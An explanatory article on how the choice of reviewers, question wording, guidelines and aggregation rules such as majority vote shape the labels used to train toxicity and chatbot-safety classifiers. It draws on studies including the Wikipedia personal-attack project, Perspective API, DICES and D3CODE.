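# How the choice of reviewers and the rules for combining their judgments shape classifier labels

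## How do several people's judgments become one training label?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as comments into toxic or acceptable, a chatbot's answers into safe or unsafe, or medical scans into healthy or diseased. Developers usually build one from people's judgments instead of writing the sorting rules themselves. They collect examples, ask people which category each one belongs in, and train a model to give similar answers for items nobody has judged. Those people are reviewers (researchers also call them annotators, raters or labellers). A project draws them from a reviewer pool, which may be a crowdsourcing site, a company's staff or a few graduate students.

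Reviewers often disagree, but a standard classifier needs one target per item. Someone therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several judgments of an item into its training label. A common choice is majority vote, which gives each item the label most of its reviewers chose. The developers then treat these labels as ground truth and count the classifier as correct only when it matches them.

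Suppose ten reviewers judge a comment that insults a particular group. Three of the four reviewers who belong to that group flag the comment as toxic, and one of the six others does. With four flags out of ten, majority vote leaves the comment unflagged. If the project had instead recruited six members of the targeted group and four people from outside it, and members and non-members flagged at the same rates as before, the expected number of flags would be 6 × 3/4 + 4 × 1/6, or about 5.2 out of ten. Changing only the mix of reviewers would therefore produce an expected majority for flagging the comment.

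The margin is thin, so a real panel could vote either way. If each reviewer votes independently at those rates, the original mix produces a majority for flagging about 11% of the time. The new mix does so about 40% of the time and ties another 30%. The recruiter's choice of reviewers therefore more than triples this comment's chance of a flag, without guaranteeing one. These numbers are invented. How much real groups differ depends on the task, and on some tasks they barely differ.

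### From a question to a tested classifier

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their paper, *Ex Machina* (2016), describes each step of their labelling pipeline.

The researchers tested several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is good practice, but it also favours wordings that hide differences in reviewers' standards. Only about 1% of a random sample of comments contained attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. About 17% of those contained attacks. Wikipedia's moderators, through their blocks, therefore helped determine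 which examples the classifier would learn from, although they didn't label any comments.

The final pool of reviewers was 4,053 crowdworkers. Each had to pass a ten-question test written by the researchers, who removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. This excluded roughly the worst 2%, most of whom were probably just clicking through. But because the researchers also wrote the answer key, a low score could mean either that a reviewer was careless or that they had a different idea of what an attack is.

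At least ten people judged each comment, and the team tried two ways of combining their answers. A hard label is a single category, so if seven of ten reviewers saw an attack, the comment is labeled an attack. A soft label is the share of reviewers who chose each category, here 0.7 for attack and 0.3 against. If only four of ten reviewers call a comment toxic, the hard label is "not toxic", the same as for a comment nobody flagged, while the soft label is 0.4. Neither label records who the four were. To find out, a developer needs disaggregated labels, which keep every reviewer's separate judgment, and some record of who the reviewers are.

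Finally, the team tested the classifier on 8,000 further comments. They collected 20 judgments on each comment and split them at random, treating ten as the correct answer and using the other ten as a human baseline. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment (0.5 is guessing). The classifier's AUC was 0.972, compared with 0.955 for three pooled reviewers and 0.985 for ten.

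That result is good but narrow. The classifier predicted the verdict of ten crowdworkers better than three others from the same pool could. If the whole pool tended to miss some kind of attack, a classifier that missed it too would not score lower. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their reviewers, who might judge attacks differently from Wikipedia's own community, and they asked who defines the truth.

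Other projects make such choices without treating them as choices. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had run or worked on labelling projects. One had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and had to decide how much text counted as one item. Her team picked longer passages because reviewers agreed more often on them. As a result, a lawyer's insinuation that was repeated three times in an exchange counted only once, even though repetition was part of the harm she wanted to measure.

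Readers usually cannot reconstruct such decisions from a finished paper. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 labelling tasks from papers at the main language technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how reviewers were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34% and described any training for only 19%. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a separate review of how researchers use human judges to evaluate long machine-written texts, reports that only about 30% of papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote (38%), then by averaging (24%) or discussion to consensus (17%).

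*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a recent shift from people writing labels to people checking a machine's suggestions. This shift makes the reviewer's contribution even harder to see. Checkers tend to confirm plausible suggestions, so high agreement among them may partly measure how persuasive the suggestions were.

### Why reviewers disagree

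Reviewers can disagree because some were careless, because the item is ambiguous, or because they hold different standards. Retraining or removing reviewers helps with carelessness but not with ambiguous items, and when reviewers hold a different standard, it deletes their view from the dataset.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity caused by instructions that leave the answer open from ambiguity caused by items that do not contain enough information for anyone to answer. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", a reviewer classifying names may reasonably call Berlin a place or an organisation, and a better guideline would fix that. Whether a comment containing a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, which the reviewer is not shown and no guideline can supply.

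Managers often assume that workers who disagree are careless. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, even though disagreement on that scale was more likely caused by the task.

Asking the same person twice can help tell the causes of disagreement apart. Someone who contradicts their own earlier answer is adding noise, or is looking at an item that could go either way. Two people who each give the same answer both times but disagree with each other probably hold different standards. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that reviewers answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Yet papers rarely report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive.

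Another way is to ask the reviewers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reviewers sorted their own disagreements. Before any correction, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they fixed errors and set aside cases where they accepted both answers as correct at once, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that reviewers disagreed but accepted the other reading as valid. People may be generous when they explain a colleague's answer, so the split between categories is approximate. Still, the results suggest that raw disagreement counts overstate real conflict, and that some real conflict remains after this sorting.

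Ten answers are too few to show what caused the disagreement over the comment with four flags. Three of the four reviewers in one group flagged it, compared with one of the six in the other, which looks like a difference of standards. With so few people, the gap could also be chance, and only the same pattern over many comments would show otherwise.

### What agreement measures

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in a single number, often Krippendorff's alpha:

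α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance makes a large difference when most items are harmless. If reviewers flag 10% of comments overall, two judgments drawn at random from the whole pool differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If two reviewers of the same comment differ 9% of the time, they agree on 91% of comments, but alpha is only 0.5 (1 − 0.09/0.18).

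Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. The Wikipedia labels reached 0.45, in line with other crowdsourced work on toxic behaviour. That is poor by the usual standard, but the labels may accurately reflect a question on which people differ. Alpha can't distinguish between these cases because its formula treats reviewers as interchangeable. If four of ten reviewers flag an item, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of reviewers disagree, whether those four belong to the targeted group or are a random mix of people.

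High agreement can be misleading because reviewers may share a misreading or all come from the same place. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this but still aimed for high agreement because they expected outsiders to demand it.

### "Apply this policy" or "say what you think"

Guidelines can greatly raise or lower agreement among reviewers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Under prescriptive guidelines, reviewers apply one standard regardless of their own opinions, while under descriptive guidelines they give those opinions. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, and a researcher who studies how people perceive hate wants descriptive ones.

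In an experiment designed to show the difference, 60 British crowdworkers in three groups of 20 judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The posts were hard cases, chosen because earlier reviewers had split two to one on them. Agreement is given as Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted much like alpha.

| Group | Instruction | Pairs in agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
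| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does it meet the criteria? (one-sentence definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had a definition and an instruction to judge objectively, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and they disagreed about the same sorts of posts. Many datasets rely on a similarly short definition. Their makers may in effect have run an opinion poll, with three to five respondents per item and no sampling plan, while believing they were applying a standard.

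Composition, the mix of people on a panel, matters more under descriptive guidelines because the label there summarizes the reviewers' own opinions. In the ten-reviewer example, composition affects the result because one group flags at a rate of three in four and the other at one in six. If a detailed policy brought both groups to the same flagging rate, swapping the group sizes of four and six would not change the expected result. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether particular groups converged, but when 94% of pairs agree, there is little room for groups to differ.

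Under a written policy, disagreement moves from the reviewers to the people who write the policy, and a group not represented among them may find its standard missing from every label. Reviewers also fill gaps in the guidelines with their own judgment, which is why Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied pool even for prescriptive work. Descriptive projects have a more expensive problem, because they need dozens or hundreds of reviewers to represent a population's opinion of a single item. One of the few studies to try this collected judgments from 641 people on just 15 examples.

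### Perspective API

Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, shows how widely one company's labelling choices can spread. It launched in 2017 and grew out of the collaboration with Wikimedia. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

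Getting from that definition to a score took several steps that users did not see. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions to reviewers let either one suffice. Three to ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and its label was the share who called it toxic, so six out of ten gave 0.6, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Jigsaw also merged "toxic" with "very toxic" and discarded every "not sure", a procedure that *TIDE* (2023) describes and copies. Discarding unsure answers can change the label substantially. If four of ten reviewers flag a comment, three clear it and three are unsure, the label moves from 0.40 to 0.57.

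Researchers then used the scores in their own work. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate text generated by language models.

Some of these researchers checked Perspective before using it. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of randomly selected tweets. The reviewers, all recruited in the United States, were given Jigsaw's definition. The researchers took a majority vote (alpha was 0.32) and used the result to set the score above which a tweet counted as toxic. This check could show only that Perspective roughly matched the majority view of American crowdworkers. Other researchers labelled datasets with Perspective,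 trained models on those labels and graded the models with Perspective, so its mistakes counted as correct answers in both training and grading.

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw had already audited its reviewers' labels for accuracy, but the audit didn't catch the problem, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*. A second audit found that most training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Each label could have been right, because the fault lay in which comments the training set contained.

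For posts hostile to Black people, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores correlated weakly with people's ratings, though somewhat more with those of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with fewer (0.17). The cause might be the original reviewers, their instructions, or the choice of comments. Nobody outside Jigsaw can find out, because the company never documented who the reviewers were.

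Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When outside researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic, and a published safety ranking of 37 language models changed order.

The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and reviewer guidelines. The labelling choices will still affect classification after the service closes, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published for its own competitions.

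## How much does a label depend on who gives it?

In the ten-reviewer example, three of the four members of the targeted group flagged the comment, compared with one of the six other reviewers. Researchers have published gaps between real groups that are more than half as large, but these were for single items chosen to illustrate the disagreement. Averaged over many items, differences by race or gender are usually much smaller, and reviewers' beliefs often predict their labels better than either does. Reviewers also disagree with their own earlier judgments almost as often as they disagree with other reviewers.

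### Which reviewers flag more comments

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 20 comments from a set of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a flag and estimated how each of the rater's traits changed the odds of a flag, holding the other traits constant.

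Odds (flags divided by non-flags) are hard to picture, so the last column below shows them as flagging rates, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Flagging rate if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
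| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Even for the larger of these effects, a big change in a pool's makeup shifts its average flagging rate only modestly. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the sample. Under the same 30% assumption, increasing their share to half would raise the pool's average flagging rate by about four percentage points.

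The averages can also hide how particular groups react to particular comments. Kumar and colleagues put all racial minorities in one category and averaged over all kinds of comments, so if Black reviewers reacted strongly to insults aimed at Black people, the results would barely show it. Religious reviewers and LGBTQ+ reviewers both flag more comments than average, but perhaps not the same ones. The dataset also overstates how often people disagree in general, because half of its comments came from the middle range of Perspective scores, where reviewers in a pilot had agreed least.

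### Beliefs about race and speech

*Annotators with Attitudes*, the paper that compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of people who held different beliefs, covers particular kinds of comment. In its first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, five used African American English and five were vulgar.

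The researchers reported correlations (r) for attitudes. For race and gender they reported Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. To compare the two, one can turn each into a share of variance, meaning how much of the spread in reviewers' ratings the trait accounts for. For a correlation this is r². For a gap between two groups with shares p and q of the sample, the conversion is

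r = d ÷ √(d² + 1/(pq))

and then r² as before. For how offensive people found the five anti-Black posts, this gives:

| Reviewer's trait | Reported effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender | d = 0.32 | 2–3% |
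| Race (Black or White) | d = 0.30 | 1% |

People who score high on one scale tend to score high on others, so these shares overlap and cannot be added up. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the sample was Black. With equal numbers of Black and White reviewers, it would be about 2%.

Black reviewers rated these posts 3.85 on average for offensiveness on the five-point scale, and White reviewers rated them 3.59. If the ratings follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a randomly chosen Black reviewer would rate the posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen White reviewer about 58% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The gap was statistically significant, but a significance test only checks for evidence that a gap isn't zero, and with 641 people even a small gap will usually pass.

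Two features of the study make the 26% for racist beliefs somewhat high. First, the scale measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and several of the posts express the same views ("I don't get government benefits just for being white"). Someone who agrees with a statement on a questionnaire is unlikely to find it offensive in a post. Second, the figure is for each person's average rating over five posts. Averaging removes some of the randomness in single ratings, so the share for any one rating would be lower.

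Other posts produced different patterns. Black and White reviewers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, contrary to what the researchers expected. Racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variance in whether reviewers called those posts racist. Traditionalism was the best predictor for vulgar posts, explaining about 6% of the variance.

The second study was closer to how projects collect labels in practice, with 173 people, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Reviewers with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but race, gender and politics were no longer significantly associated with those ratings. The researchers measured each attitude with only one question and had far fewer people than in the first study, so weaker results were likely even if the underlying associations were the same.

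### Chatbot safety and national differences

Most of the early evidence came from toxicity research. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied chatbot safety instead in *DICES Dataset*, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For one part of the dataset, 123 Americans, recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups, each rated all 350 conversations. The team then dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 judgments per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

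*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this data. A user writes that they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black reviewers, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White reviewers. A majority vote would therefore label it unsafe if only the Black reviewers voted, but not if only the White reviewers did.

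That is a gap of 34 points, and the history of lynching is an obvious explanation. But the groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers also chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't evidence of how far the two groups usually diverge.

Across all 1,340 conversations and 252 reviewers, Homan and colleagues found that combinations of traits mattered and that race and gender interacted most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also report that Indigenous reviewers were especially sensitive to more harmful conversations. Only ten reviewers identified as Indigenous, so a few unusual individuals could strongly influence that result.

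The widest split in the dataset was between Google's in-house safety experts and the crowd, not between demographic groups. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts write the guidelines that reviewers follow, so they may have applied a stricter policy, or they may have spotted harms that others missed.

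Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, compared how people in 21 countries judge offensiveness. They recruited 4,309 people, grouped the countries into eight regions, and had at least three people from every region rate each of 4,554 English comments. The regions split evenly on some comments. For example, majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a remark about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and two Asian regions did not. Comments that mentioned a social group divided the regions most.

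Yet people from the same region hardly agreed with each other. On a reliability score interpreted much like Krippendorff's alpha, agreement within regions ran from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement between people in different regions from 0.09 to 0.11. North Americans agreed with one another 1.3 times as much as with outsiders, but the scores were only 0.14 and 0.11. Half the comments were likely to cause disagreement, which lowers all these scores. Even so, a reviewer's region is a poor predictor of how that reviewer will judge a given comment. The regional verdicts also come from as few as three people each, so some of the differences between regions are probably due to sampling chance.

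Davani and colleagues let reviewers answer "I do not understand this message" and dropped those answers from the analysis. They noticed that some groups chose that option more often than others. Women chose it for 5% of comments and men for 3%. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for 6%, three times as often as people in Sub-Saharan Africa. A project that recruits a balanced pool and discards unsure answers therefore ends up with a slightly less balanced set of labels.

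### Group effects that disappear under stricter tests

Twenty ratings from one person are weaker evidence about a group than one rating from each of twenty people, because a strict reviewer is strict every time. An analysis that treats all the ratings as independent will count that one person's strictness repeatedly.

Pei and Jurgens matched the reviewers for their POPQUORN dataset to the US population by sex, age and race. Their paper, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), reports that traits such as gender and age affected the ratings. The part of the dataset on offensive comments has about 13,000 usable ratings from 262 people, or about 50 each. If lasting differences between individuals made up 10% of the variance in ratings (an invented but modest figure), those 13,000 ratings would be only as informative as about 2,200 independent ones for comparing groups. The margins of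 error would be 2.4 times wider than if all the ratings were independent.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN and three other datasets of harmful language with a model that gives every reviewer and every comment its own baseline. They tested up to 5,264 possible effects at once, including reviewers' traits, features of the text and combinations of the two. The model pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and the researchers kept only the effects whose 90% interval excluded zero.

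In POPQUORN, and in a dataset of hate speech ratings by 1,385 people, no reviewer trait reliably predicted ratings by itself, but some combinations of factors did. Older reviewers' ratings rose more steeply with the number of hateful words in a comment. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These differences largely cancel when averaged over everyone, so a researcher who looked only at age would conclude that it didn't matter.

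The team then split the D3CODE reviewers into two random halves to check whether the same effects appeared in both, and about half did. The only reviewer trait that had an effect on its own in both halves was how much a person values protecting others from harm. A project that repeats its labelling with new people of the same demographic mix should therefore expect some of its group differences to change.

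The researchers fitted the model to three separate subsets of Kumar's data. Only two reviewer characteristics remained in the model for all three: whether the reviewer was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Religion and LGBTQ+ identity, which were prominent in the original analysis, did not remain by themselves in all three.

Attitudes had an advantage over demographics in this comparison because both surviving attitudes are opinions about the comment being rated. Learning that someone wants a comment removed is nearly the same as learning that they find it toxic. Including those answers can also hide a real group difference. If LGBTQ+ reviewers call more comments toxic and also want more of them removed, the effect of identity will show up as an effect of the removal answer. The three subsets also covered only about 16% of the data, which makes modest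 effects harder to detect. Maurer and colleagues give good reason to distrust a demographic effect found in a single dataset, but they haven't shown that identity makes no difference.

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 British crowdworkers relabel 1,600 posts for a small study of sexism labels, *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. After correction for multiple tests, the reviewers' gender was not significantly associated with their labels, but their scores on three attitude scales were. Reviewers who scored high on hostility to feminism or on support for social hierarchies labelled fewer posts sexist, and those who scored high on authoritarianism labelled more.

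But the estimate for gender was large. It implies that men had about three times the odds of calling a post sexist, though the range runs from barely any difference to nine times the odds. The result was not significant, but 43 people were too few to tell whether gender mattered. The attitude results are also uncertain. The effect of authoritarianism appeared among people who scored "high" but was not significant among those who scored "very high", and alpha for the whole group was 0.02, almost exactly what chance would give.

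Reviewers' demographics matter least on tasks with little social content. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which demographics did not consistently explain differences in how reviewers judged word similarity, sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which tries to predict individual reviewers' labels, also reports no relevant association between those labels and the reviewers' backgrounds.

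Individual habits can still be strong on such tasks. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a dataset in which four reviewers decided whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. One chose "neither" most often, another favoured "contradicts", and agreement between pairs of reviewers was only moderate (kappa of 0.31 to 0.41). Four people are too few to show whether these differences are related to the reviewers' personal characteristics.

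### The same reviewer, two weeks later

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found in *Consistency is Key* that reviewers answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time. They asked crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then asked again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds.

| Task | Two reviewers agree | One reviewer repeats the same answer |
|---|---|---|
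| Offensive language | 68% | 74% |
| Sentiment | 64% | 69% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 59% | 73% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76% | 81% |

Even the most consistent reviewer repeated only 82% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 68%. Inattention may explain some of the inconsistency, though every reviewer recruited had a perfect approval record on the platform.

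These figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose one reviewer flags a certain comment with probability p each time they see it, and another flags it with probability q. Each will sometimes contradict themselves. The rate at which they contradict each other exceeds their average rate of self-contradiction by exactly (p − q)², which is zero if they share a standard.

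On offensive language, two reviewers disagreed 31.7% of the time and a single reviewer changed their answer 25.6% of the time. Lasting differences between reviewers therefore account for the remaining 6.1 points, about a fifth of the disagreement. That fifth includes any disagreement on these comments that comes from race, gender, politics or personal taste.

The estimate is crude because it rests on 16 people and 50 comments, and because the researchers picked comments on which earlier reviewers had disagreed. Individuals are likely to waver on such comments too. On a comment like the one about the lynching tree, the lasting part could be much bigger.

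*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports, by contrast, that stable individual tendencies and alignments between reviewers mattered more than ambiguous items did in its case study. Its analysis splits the variation in a set of labels into parts due to the item, the reviewer, and particular pairs of reviewers who regularly agree or clash. The two results are compatible if stability varies by task, and perhaps also by how hard the chosen items are. Neither shows that the stable part follows demographic lines, since two people of the same age, race and gender can have quite different lasting standards.

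Abercrombie and colleagues also tested whether repeat labelling can separate matters of opinion from ambiguous items. Two researchers classified the items by hand, but their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement figures, and the two barely agreed with each other on some of the tasks. Repeat labelling shows how stable a label is, but it hasn't yet proved to be a reliable way to tell which kind an individual item is.

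### What the reviewer is asked

The same people give different labels when the question changes. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 225 people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About one in ten said a toxic post might be unconstructive or off-topic, but nobody said this of a hateful post. A developer who swaps one of these words for another changes what counts as a positive label, even if the reviewers stay the same.

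The wording of a question can also determine whether two groups of reviewers give different answers. In the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black reviewers rated the anti-Black posts as somewhat more offensive than White reviewers did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

*Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2023) compared two ways to collect labels, and developers may not notice when they switch from one to the other. Suppose a building bans aggressive-looking dogs. Developers can show reviewers the rule and ask whether a dog in a photo breaks it, or they can ask only whether the dog looks aggressive and apply the rule themselves afterwards. The second method led to more dogs being labeled as violations. Reviewers seem to be more lenient when they know their answer will count against someone.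 A classifier trained on the factual answers would therefore enforce the rule more harshly than the people who gave those answers.

The number of questions also affects the label. DICES reviewers answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made a reviewer's verdict "unsafe". If a reviewer had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, independently, they would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. Xu and Jurgens list other such influences, including the order of the items, fatigue, and finer rating scales, which produce more disagreement than a yes-or-no choice.

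Who the reviewers are is often not the biggest influence on a label. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, whereas in D3CODE, sharing a region raised reviewers' reliability score by at most 0.04. The two studies measured agreement on different scales, and guidelines can make people agree on a standard that some group would reject. Still, a vague question is probably a bigger problem than an unbalanced pool of reviewers.

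### Labels that a model suggests first

Reviewers who check a model's labels tend to confirm them, because accepting a plausible label takes less effort than working out an objection. Munir and colleagues call this anchoring bias. In the ten-reviewer example, recruiting more members of the targeted group raised the chance of a majority for flagging the comment from 11% to 40%. Suppose instead that the mix of reviewers stays the same, but they are all told that a model labeled the comment toxic, and a third of those who would have cleared it flag it. The chance of a majority for flagging becomes 64%. If they are told that the model labeled it harmless, and a third of those who would have flagged it clear it, the chance falls to about 1%. The one-third is invented, and real rates will depend on the task and on how much people trust the model. But even moderate deference could outweigh a large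 change in who the reviewers are, and adding more reviewers doesn't cancel it out, because it pushes them all in the same direction.

Closer agreement among reviewers anchored by a model's draft is sometimes harmless. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studies people who mark events in videos, some of them starting from such a draft. If the draft makes reviewers agree more closely on when an event begins, it may only have removed arbitrary differences of a second or two. If they also stop disagreeing about whether the event was abnormal, the draft may have replaced their judgment. A single agreement figure combines these effects, so the researchers measured disagreement about timing and labels separately, and also tracked reviewers' edits.

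A developer can run a simpler check by withholding the model's suggestions on a random sample of items. If reviewers' labels match the suggestions much less often on those items than on the others, seeing the suggestions caused some of the agreement.

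## Does a classifier change when different people label its data?

Differences between reviewers affect users only if the classifier learns them. It may not, because training fits thousands of labels at once, and disagreement that follows no pattern can cancel out. To test which differences the classifier learns, researchers train a separate classifier on the labels from each group of reviewers, using the same comments and method, and compare the results.

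### Men's labels and women's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested this with 100,000 comments from the Wikipedia labelling project. About ten crowdworkers had rated each comment for toxicity. For every comment that both men and women had rated, the researchers drew ten of the men's ratings at random, allowing repeats, and used the average as the label. They did the same with the women's ratings and with an even mix of the two, then trained a classifier on each set of labels. They repeated this ten times to get 30 classifiers, each a simple model that adds up weights for single words and two-word phrases.

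The table shows the true positive rate, which is the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches.

| Classifier trained on | Comments women called toxic | Comments men called toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Women's labels | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Switching the training labels from men's to women's changed the rate by 0.01, while switching the test labels changed it by 0.04. Even the classifiers trained on women's labels caught fewer of the comments women called toxic than of those men called toxic. The paper describes this as more false positives for women, but its figures show more missed toxic comments, which are false negatives. The classifiers recognized harmless comments about equally well on both sets of labels.

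One likely reason is that the women's labels were noisier. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did (alpha of 0.47 against 0.49). About 29% of the workers were women and 56% were men, so a typical comment had ratings from about three women and five or six men. Ten draws from three people mostly repeat the same opinions. By a rough calculation, the variance due to chance was about one and a half times as large in the women's averages as in the men's. One unusual reviewer could therefore get a comment labeled "toxic", which no classifier could have predicted from the text.

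Two other results fit this explanation. The classifiers trained on the mix, which drew on more people per comment, detected more toxic comments on every test set. The men's and women's classifiers also relied on largely the same words, but the most offensive ones tended to carry more weight in the men's. Noisy labels weaken the link between a word and a comment's label, so they would shrink the weights in the women's classifiers even if men and women had identical standards.

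Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, ran a similar experiment without the imbalance. They used the Wikipedia project's labels for personal attacks and kept only comments that at least six people from each group had judged. For each group, they trained 20 classifiers, each time randomly drawing six of the group's reviewers per comment and using their labels. Their model was DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that can use context that word counts don't capture. They also compared groups by first language, age and education.

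The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were right (1 is perfect). "Other group" means men for women, native speakers for non-native speakers, and so on.

| Test labels from | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.768 |
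| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.861 |

With six reviewers of each gender, women's labels were no harder to predict than men's. This supports the idea that the earlier gap came partly from having too few women per comment. The comparison is loose because reviewers in the two studies answered different questions and the studies report different scores. Al Kuwatly and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the task.

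The middle column is higher in five of eight rows, and its average advantage is less than 0.01. It would be higher in every row if each classifier had learned its own group's idea of an attack. For language, age and education, one group's classifier did better against both groups' labels. The classifier trained on native speakers' labels even predicted non-native speakers' labels better than the one trained on non-native speakers' own labels. Classifiers trained on labels from native speakers, and those trained on labels from people with a high school education or less, caught more attacks on every test set. These groups may be better at spotting attacks, as Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest for native speakers, or they may flag more comments overall.

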